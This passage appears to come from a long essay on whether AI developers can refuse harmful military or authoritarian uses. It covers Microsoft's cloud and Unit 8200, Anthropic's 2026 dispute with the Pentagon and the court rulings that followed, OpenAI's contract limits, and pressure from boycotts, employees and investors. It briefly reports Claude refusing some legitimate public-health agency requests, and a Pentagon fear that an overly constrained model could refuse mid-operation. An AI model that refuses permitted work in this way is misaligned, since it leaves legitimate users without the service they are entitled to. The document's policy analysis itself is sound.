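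If the danger comes from the customer rather than the weapon, the supplier's power to refuse depends largely on where the software runs.

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, which ran its software on its own computers, investigated and in September disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It said it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other business with the Israeli military.

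Microsoft had profited from the arrangement and was able to end it, but the company acted only after journalists had made it public, partly because it doesn't normally look at what customers store. The *Guardian*'s sources also said that the unit had moved the data within days of the first report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's refusal caused the unit some delay and trouble, but whether it had a lasting effect depended on whether Amazon would host the data.

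Meta had much less control over Llama because it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence forbade military use, but as with CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, Meta earned nothing from the users and couldn't cut them off. It could have refused them effectively only before it published the weights. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, and a research paper about a tool is weak evidence that an army uses it.

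A year later Reuters reported that Chinese military procurement documents named the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. The licence for DeepSeek's best-known open model permits almost any use, so Norinco could sell the vehicle without paying DeepSeek for the model. Once a capable Chinese model is free to download, an American company does less to limit China's army by withholding its own model, although it may still deny the army any advantage that model has over the Chinese one.

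Evidence that general AI developers sell military systems to authoritarian states is harder to find. The nearest prominent case is a civilian project in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data centre there with G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. OpenAI says the aim of its programme for other countries is a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI". OpenAI, G42 and the chipmakers also stand to profit. There is no public evidence that the Emirati military uses the site.

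OpenAI could refuse such use, because it keeps the weights of its strongest models private and can close accounts. The American government can also withhold chips. Both steps would be harder to take once the partners have spent billions on construction. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that some important partners of the United States don't fit a "democracy-based framework", and it leaves itself to weigh their strategic value against their record on rights.

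### The best case for supplying them

A well-armed country may deter attacks. Suppose a government would gain 100 from conquering its neighbour and lose 60 from fighting, whether it won or not. With a 70% chance of winning, the expected value of an attack is 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10. If AI strengthens the neighbour's defence and cuts that chance to 50%, the expected value falls to −10 and the government doesn't attack. In this case, a developer that refused to supply the neighbour would make war more likely.

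Deterrence can still fail in this example. If the attacker acquires equally good AI, its chance of winning may return to 70%. If the neighbour's system won't be ready until next year, the attacker has a reason to strike now. A system that the neighbour keeps secret can't deter the attacker. Supplying a defender is most useful when the attacker knows about the system and can't easily copy it.

Supporters also hope that AI will make force more precise. OpenAI argues that it may reduce error, and a model that detects a school beside a target could save lives. But even if each strike is more accurate, deaths could rise if AI also leads to more strikes. If an army carries out 100 strikes a month and 10% hit the wrong target, it makes 10 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but helps the army find enough targets for 1,000 strikes, it makes 50. The benefit is clearest where the army would have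 carried out the same strikes anyway.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, warned in The Intercept's article that language models' inaccuracy would make military operations less precise. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but armies rarely publish the error rates that would show whether the models are now good enough for this work.

OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. An executive who vetoes a lawful operation has no mandate from voters. But a company that declines a contract hasn't taken over defence policy, because the government can buy from another company or build its own system. This objection is weaker if one developer is far ahead of the rest.

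Elections also do little to protect foreigners, and legislators had left many of the decisions open. In April 2026 Axios reported that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI. OpenAI says it supports such legislation, which is consistent with its argument, but for now officials and companies set the limits in contracts.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits that apply to every customer. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued in a statement to the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). That principle would rule out some weapons even for a democracy defending itself, and this is where it conflicts most sharply with the case for deterrence.

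### One verb in Geneva

In Geneva in November 2026, states tried to agree on limits for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, JURIST reports. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

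*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a treaty supporter's account of how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, most states backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, they were discussing an "instrument" whose legal force they would settle later. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

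An expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, but the United States and Russia can each still veto binding rules.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. Such a treaty might discourage the weapons' use and would bind suppliers in the countries that joined, but probably not the largest military buyers of AI.

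Developers that accept any "lawful" use rely on the law to set limits, and it contains few rules specifically about autonomy. The general laws of war still apply, including the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. A developer that wants a stricter limit has to put it in the contract, but the Pentagon can turn to a rival that doesn't insist on one.

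## What happened when a developer refused a military's terms?

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the company was one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers. In February 2026, in a dispute over the limits in its contract, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor.

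The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the government did not dispute most of the events she describes.

### Two exceptions

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were already looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

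At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million agreement of July 2025. That autumn, while discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, it asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording to be included in every Pentagon AI contract.

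Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in a public letter (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He objected to surveillance partly because of gaps in the law. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI could combine many of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would permit this kind of surveillance.

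Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current AI models too unreliable to run them. He called partly autonomous weapons vital to defending democracies and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. He offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, but it did not accept. Anthropic could drop this objection if models and safeguards improved, whereas the Red Cross wants to keep force under human control however well the machines work.

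### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. That would leave the two sides little to argue over, unless they defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently, as Fortune (2026) pointed out they might. For example, an official who thinks surveillance means only what requires a warrant could buy millions of location records and sincerely deny conducting surveillance.

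They also disagreed about who should decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Officers who plan an operation around software need to know it will work. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the military call them in real time to ask for exceptions. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to call back. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

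Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic couldn't have done so, because it has no access to a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government dropped this argument in court.

It is reasonable to hold a weaker version of the worry, that a model may refuse a legitimate request because its developer trained it to be cautious. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Testing should catch most such refusals before an operation, though perhaps not all.

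These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. They don't explain why it needed to stop other people from dealing with Anthropic, especially since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

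If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for unrelated work, such as answering customers' emails.

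The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for cyber defence, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

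### What OpenAI agreed to

Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's last statement. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic had complained that the compromise wording it received would let the government disregard the safeguards "at will".

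In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, which bars its models from making certain high-stakes decisions automatically. It also argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons at present | Models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
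| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if it is lawful | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. From 2 March, no deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with bought data |
| Control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud behind its own safety filters, with security-cleared staff involved |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Could use Claude | Need a new agreement, under the 2 March update |

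OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's demand, because Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a weapon that chooses its own targets might satisfy. Lawfare objected that Hegseth can also rewrite the directive at any time. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed. But in the published excerpts, the directive's date appears only in a sentence about testing weapons, not in the one about human control. The missing date could matter because in June the president ordered an update to the directive.

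Running the models only in the cloud is a more practical limit, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a distant data centre. But a drone with a working link could, and a cloud model could also choose targets before a weapon takes off. So OpenAI's confidence that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons depends on its filters and staff as well as on where the models run.

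The surveillance clause improved considerably on 2 March. It now covers purchased data, the example Amodei had given four days earlier, so Anthropic's refusal may have helped its rival get better terms. The clause still prohibits only intentional surveillance, and the two sides could disagree about whether the surveillance is intentional when an analyst searches a large database for foreigners and also finds Americans.

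OpenAI's safeguards also make it harder to believe that the Pentagon punished Anthropic because it feared interference from a supplier. OpenAI can update its filters while the military is using its models, whereas Anthropic had no such control over Claude. The government's lawyers eventually relied on the argument that Anthropic's public criticism had made it untrustworthy.

Amodei wrote in a memo to staff, which The Information published, that Anthropic was out of favour because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. He also called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". There is no public evidence that OpenAI president Greg Brockman's gift to a pro-Trump group affected the contract.

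OpenAI has quoted parts of its contract but hasn't released the full text. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether other clauses weaken the quoted ones, how OpenAI's filters define a forbidden request, or whether the filters have ever blocked one. The announcement lists no amendment after 2 March, though the two sides may have privately agreed to later ones. xAI's terms are even less clear. Lewin said xAI had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but Lawfare reports that it agreed to no restrictions.

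### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged him in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin's court in California considered the designation under a law that Congress passed after becoming concerned in 2010 about sabotage of military computer systems. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases.

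Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and gave her full ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the government had denied the company a proper chance to respond before punishing it. The law she was applying concerns an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

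The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin rejected this argument because the Pentagon had praised the company and cleared it for secret work for two years under the same limits, and had mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. She agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

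The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement during a war to spare one company a financial loss (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld that designation two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

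At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed how unpredictable AI is. One of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Unpredictability is a reason to be careful with every supplier's models, but it can't by itself justify excluding only Anthropic, because the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The case for excluding Anthropic has to rest on its restrictions or on distrust of the company.

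Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the word "not" is almost certainly missing from the summary.

The two rulings conflict only in part. The 2018 law doesn't require an adversary, so the designation under it could be legal even if the other isn't. But the judges looked at the same events and disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can use it in their other work.

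On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

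### What the refusal cost

The punishment put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than its two-year agreement with the Pentagon, which could pay at most $100 million a year on average. The company told Judge Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's average yearly maximum.

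Most of this loss probably never happened, because Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures after four weeks. In that time more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Judge Lin gave these reports little weight because her order was already protecting the company by then.

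The loss of the Pentagon's own business is more certain. If the agreement paid out evenly, Anthropic still had about $140 million to earn when Hegseth cut it off, and it also lost work through defence contractors. According to Defense News, the company maintains that the designation has cost it billions, but it has an obvious reason to give a high figure while it is suing. Leaving aside any customers the refusal attracted, a loss in the hundreds of millions seems more likely, though the published figures are too vague to rule out a larger one.

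The loss will grow if the Pentagon buys much more AI. Anthropic can't compete for that business while the designation stands.

### A quick replacement and a warning

The Pentagon found a willing rival within hours, much as the replaceability argument predicts. Replacing Claude was slower, since the military gave itself six months to remove it. The refusal may also have changed the terms the Pentagon got, by helping OpenAI obtain the clause on bought data. But the companies that joined the classified networks in May still agreed to "lawful operational use", so Anthropic's refusal did not set minimum terms for later suppliers.

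Through competition alone, Anthropic would have lost one customer. The government posed a much larger threat because it was using its powers over other companies as well as its own budget. Judge Lin concluded that it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which could also influence other developers. Suppose another developer has a contract worth $100 million a year and thinks that refusing a demand carries a 5% chance of a $2 billion loss. That risk adds an expected $100 million to the cost of refusing, equal to a year's revenue from the contract. The appeals ruling makes such a threat more believable because it shows that at least part of the punishment can survive in court.

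A small company with one large customer might have given in, and outsiders might not have heard about it. Anthropic describes the two limits as essential to its founding purpose, and it could afford to lose the money. Amodei says the company had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The government might also have reacted less harshly to a quieter refusal. Google kept its relationship with the Pentagon after leaving the drone-swarm contest, but Google had only declined to compete for one project, while Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon on its own conditions. The comparison therefore can't show how much the publicity mattered. Another administration might simply have changed suppliers. And if the full appeals court rehears the case and sides with Anthropic, the next developer will have less to fear from refusing.

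## Do customers, employees and investors punish harmful uses?

Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it gained users. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on Friday 27 February 2026, and some customers responded by deleting ChatGPT. US deletions of the app were 295% higher on Saturday than on Friday, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday. The harm to OpenAI depends on how many people left and whether they stayed away.

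### The weekend when people deleted ChatGPT

The figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives these changes from one day to the next:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Worldwide daily users, Monday 2 March | +3% | +10% |

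ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's, so its lead would have grown that Monday even though Claude seems to be catching up quickly. If Claude had 1 million daily users and ChatGPT had 60 million, a 10% rise would add 100,000 people to Claude's audience and a 3% rise would add 1.8 million to ChatGPT's.

The 295% rise is misleading for a similar reason, because few people delete an app on an ordinary day. Suppose an app has 50 million American users and 25,000 of them normally delete it each day. A 295% rise would mean another 73,750 people deleting it that day, or about 0.15% of its users. Some people who deleted the ChatGPT app may also have kept using ChatGPT on its website.

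Chatbot use also probably falls on Saturdays and recovers on Mondays regardless of the news, because many people use chatbots for work. ChatGPT's US daily users were down only 2% from the previous week.

People also had other reasons to switch. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude was already among the ten most downloaded apps. It had ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* adds that some users who left ChatGPT cited Greg Brockman's donation to a pro-Trump group.

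### Six months later

*Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then levelled off at around 950 million from May to August. The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45% over the year.

ChatGPT kept growing as well, passing a billion weekly users in August and reaching 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. But its market share fell from more than half in January to 46.4% by the end of May, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). That measure probably understates ChatGPT's lead, since its users open it so often. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More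 Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had over four fifths of all sessions on six chatbots in September.

The boycott may therefore have slowed OpenAI's growth, but it didn't shrink the company's audience. Any slowdown is also hard to attribute to the Pentagon agreement, because Anthropic released popular products that spring. Google's Gemini reached 27.7% of the market by May, although Google had signed its own classified agreement in April. If many people had been choosing a chatbot based on its maker's military work, Gemini's growth should have slowed too.

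The best evidence that customers influenced OpenAI is the change to its Pentagon contract. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "shouldn’t have rushed" its announcement and promised an amendment on domestic surveillance. The new wording arrived within three days of the first deletions. Customers were not OpenAI's only critics, so they can't take all the credit. OpenAI kept the agreement, but it was presumably worried about the backlash, since it got a better clause from the Pentagon over a weekend.

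Conditions for a boycott were close to ideal in this case, because the dispute was front-page news, a rival had publicly refused the same work, and switching took a few minutes. But a voter who reads a fabricated article without knowing which model wrote it can't tell which developer to boycott. Drivers who overpay for petrol can't boycott the developer of the pricing software either, because its customer is the petrol station. Some customers also punish restraint, such as the business that moved work to a rival's model after the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

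### Google and Project Maven

Employees often know about a harmful project long before customers do. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When news of it spread inside the company early in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

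The signatories made up less than 5% of the workforce, but in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later it published a set of AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. That October it withdrew from a contest for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may not have given up much by withdrawing.

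Giving up Maven itself cost Google little. Google told staff the contract was worth about $9 million. Leaked emails suggested that it could grow to $250 million a year, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $137 billion in 2018. The Pentagon carried on without Google, and Palantir now supplies its Maven system, so the employees had much less effect on the military than on their own company.

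Google then gradually reversed its position. In 2022 it won a share of the cloud contract that replaced the one it had abandoned. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted work. In February 2025 it deleted the weapons pledge. Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

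Staff tried again in 2026. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who criticised the wording of Google's Pentagon contract, spent months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, drafted limits for government contracts in his own time, and finally messaged the chief executive. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in, but it signed the contract in April without evaluating Turner's proposed limits.

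Several people then resigned. René Mayrhofer, who had a leading role in Android security, left in June and wrote in his farewell message that he hoped Google's leaders would rediscover their moral compass (Stenlund (2026), in *Google-chef lämnar i protest*). Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the deal. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

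Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, had left earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google had no veto and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews. Liguori said that colleagues feared retaliation and that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process and has strict rules against retaliation. There is no public sign that it changed the agreement.

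### When scarce staff have power

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of objecting to an organisation. Exit means leaving it, by quitting, selling or boycotting. Voice means staying and pressing it to change. Google's employees used both methods in 2018 and again in 2026, with opposite results.

Employees' threats to leave work if losing them would cost the company more than the harmful work earns. Suppose a military contract brings in $30 million a year in profit, and each researcher who leaves costs the company $2 million in recruitment and delays. Three resignations would cost $6 million, so the company would keep the contract, but sixteen would cost $32 million, enough to make it reconsider. An employee who expects only two colleagues to follow therefore has little reason to resign first, especially if leaving means giving up valuable shares. Participants in the mouse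 experiment faced the same difficulty, with much less money at stake.

OpenAI's staff successfully pressured the company in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and many were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company surviving.

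The Google employees who objected in 2026 had none of these advantages. Most of the other large American developers had signed similar agreements, so a researcher who wanted to avoid military work had few places to go. Google also had more to lose by refusing than in 2018, because the military market had grown and the government had just shown, in its treatment of Anthropic, what it might do to a supplier that insisted on its own terms.

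OpenAI's case also shows that staff won't necessarily use their power to prevent harm. They used it to defeat the non-profit board that was meant to oversee the company. An independent review later found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of safety concerns. Employees who own shares gain from profitable contracts, as other investors do.

When the employees most troubled by a contract quit, they can weaken the opposition that remains, because those who stay are on average more comfortable with the contract and the next protest starts with fewer supporters. Employees have more influence when they publicize their resignations or threaten to resign than when they leave one at a time.

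AI developers may also come to depend less on their staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, concludes that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI. A developer that can do more of its research with AI has less to fear from a walkout by researchers.

### Selling the shares or voting them

Investors have a choice much like the employees'. They can sell their shares in a company that does harm, or keep them and vote. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales find that voting is usually better than selling.

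In one model of divestment, a firm can produce in a dirty way or pay extra to be clean, and its managers choose whichever gives the higher share price. If responsible investors sell their shares in a dirty firm, the price falls, and managers clean up only if the fall is larger than the cost of cleaning up. But the lower price attracts buyers who don't mind dirty production. Their purchases reverse most of the fall, so the firm stays dirty. Selling achieves the best outcome for society only if nearly everyone cares a great deal about the harm.

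Voting against a harmful use requires much less altruism. Suppose a shareholder owns 1% of the developer in the invented election contract. Her share of the $4 million profit is $40,000. Her vote matters only if it decides the result, and then voting against the contract costs her $40,000 and saves the public $40 million. She should therefore vote against it if she cares about a dollar lost by the public more than a thousandth as much as a dollar of her own. If she sells her shares instead, the buyer may vote for the contract.

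The argument works only if most shareholders are responsible investors. If most care only about money, voting fails and selling is the better of two weak options. Shareholders must also be able to vote on the decision, but managers rarely ask them about individual contracts. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are not binding, and fund managers cast many of the votes on behalf of savers who never hear about those votes.

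### Does divestment make capital more expensive?

Research on actual share prices mostly supports the pessimistic view that selling shares does little to punish a company. If investors with a fifth of all wealth refuse to own companies that make up 5% of the market, everyone else has to hold those shares, which become 6.25% of their portfolios. They will want only a slightly higher return for being less diversified, because these shares mostly rise and fall with the rest of the market.

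In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that responsible investors would need to hold more than 80% of all wealth to raise the cost of capital of the companies they avoid by one percentage point. They also could not detect any effect when companies entered or left an ethical share index.

Some older evidence suggests that investors do punish companies that sell harmful products. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies had returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than similar shares. Investors may have demanded the extra return to hold these shares, which would make it more expensive for the companies to raise capital. Later researchers attributed most of the difference to how profitable such companies are.

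Even if investors raised an AI developer's financing costs, its behavior might not improve. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing costs rose, perhaps because they could no longer afford long-term improvements. An AI developer short of money might similarly cut its safety team or accept a contract it would rather refuse, which would be consistent with Shleifer's account of competition.

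These studies cover companies with thousands of potential shareholders. A young AI developer may need $10 billion from a few dozen investors, any of whom can make their investment conditional on how the company behaves. Refusing to invest could therefore influence a young developer more than a publicly traded company, although a founder can often find a less demanding investor.

### Microsoft, Norway and the Gulf

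Critics of the military and surveillance uses of AI have so far fared badly in shareholder votes. In 2019 a proposal that Amazon stop selling facial recognition to governments won 2.4% of votes. A milder one, asking for an independent study of the technology's harms, won 27.5%. In December 2025, after the *Guardian* revealed how Israel's military had used Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's shareholders, as its board had recommended, rejected a proposal that the company report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems.

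Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, supported the Microsoft proposal. It owned about 1.35% of Microsoft, worth around $50 billion. For two decades the fund had excluded companies on the advice of an ethics council. In August 2025 it sold its shares in Caterpillar because the Israeli authorities were using the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property.

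In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament stopped the country's sovereign wealth fund from excluding more companies on ethical grounds while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which provide cloud services to Israel. These companies made up so much of the world's stock markets that selling them would have left the fund much less diversified. Even an investor famous for its ethics was therefore unwilling to divest from the companies where divestment would have mattered most. It could still vote as a shareholder, but it was outvoted.

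Anthropic also had to decide which investors to accept. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this money it would be much harder to keep up with the best AI companies. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He said Anthropic would seek purely financial investments that gave the Gulf states no control. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic that September.

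The restriction on control is sensible, but an investor can have influence without votes. A company that has raised $10 billion and expects to need as much again next year has a reason not to offend its investors. Amodei also used a version of the replaceability argument in his memo when he argued that rivals were already taking Gulf money.

### Shareholders who cannot win a vote

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no say. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty gives directors some legal protection if they turn down profitable work.

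Votes depend on the class of share, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains.

| Who holds it | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Elects four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, one share between them | 50.1% of votes on almost everything else, including the other three directors |
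| The public and other ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote on their special shares, except where the law requires one |
| Employees | A vote on a few limited matters |

The public can therefore be outvoted even if every ordinary share is voted the same way. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the public's. The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days.

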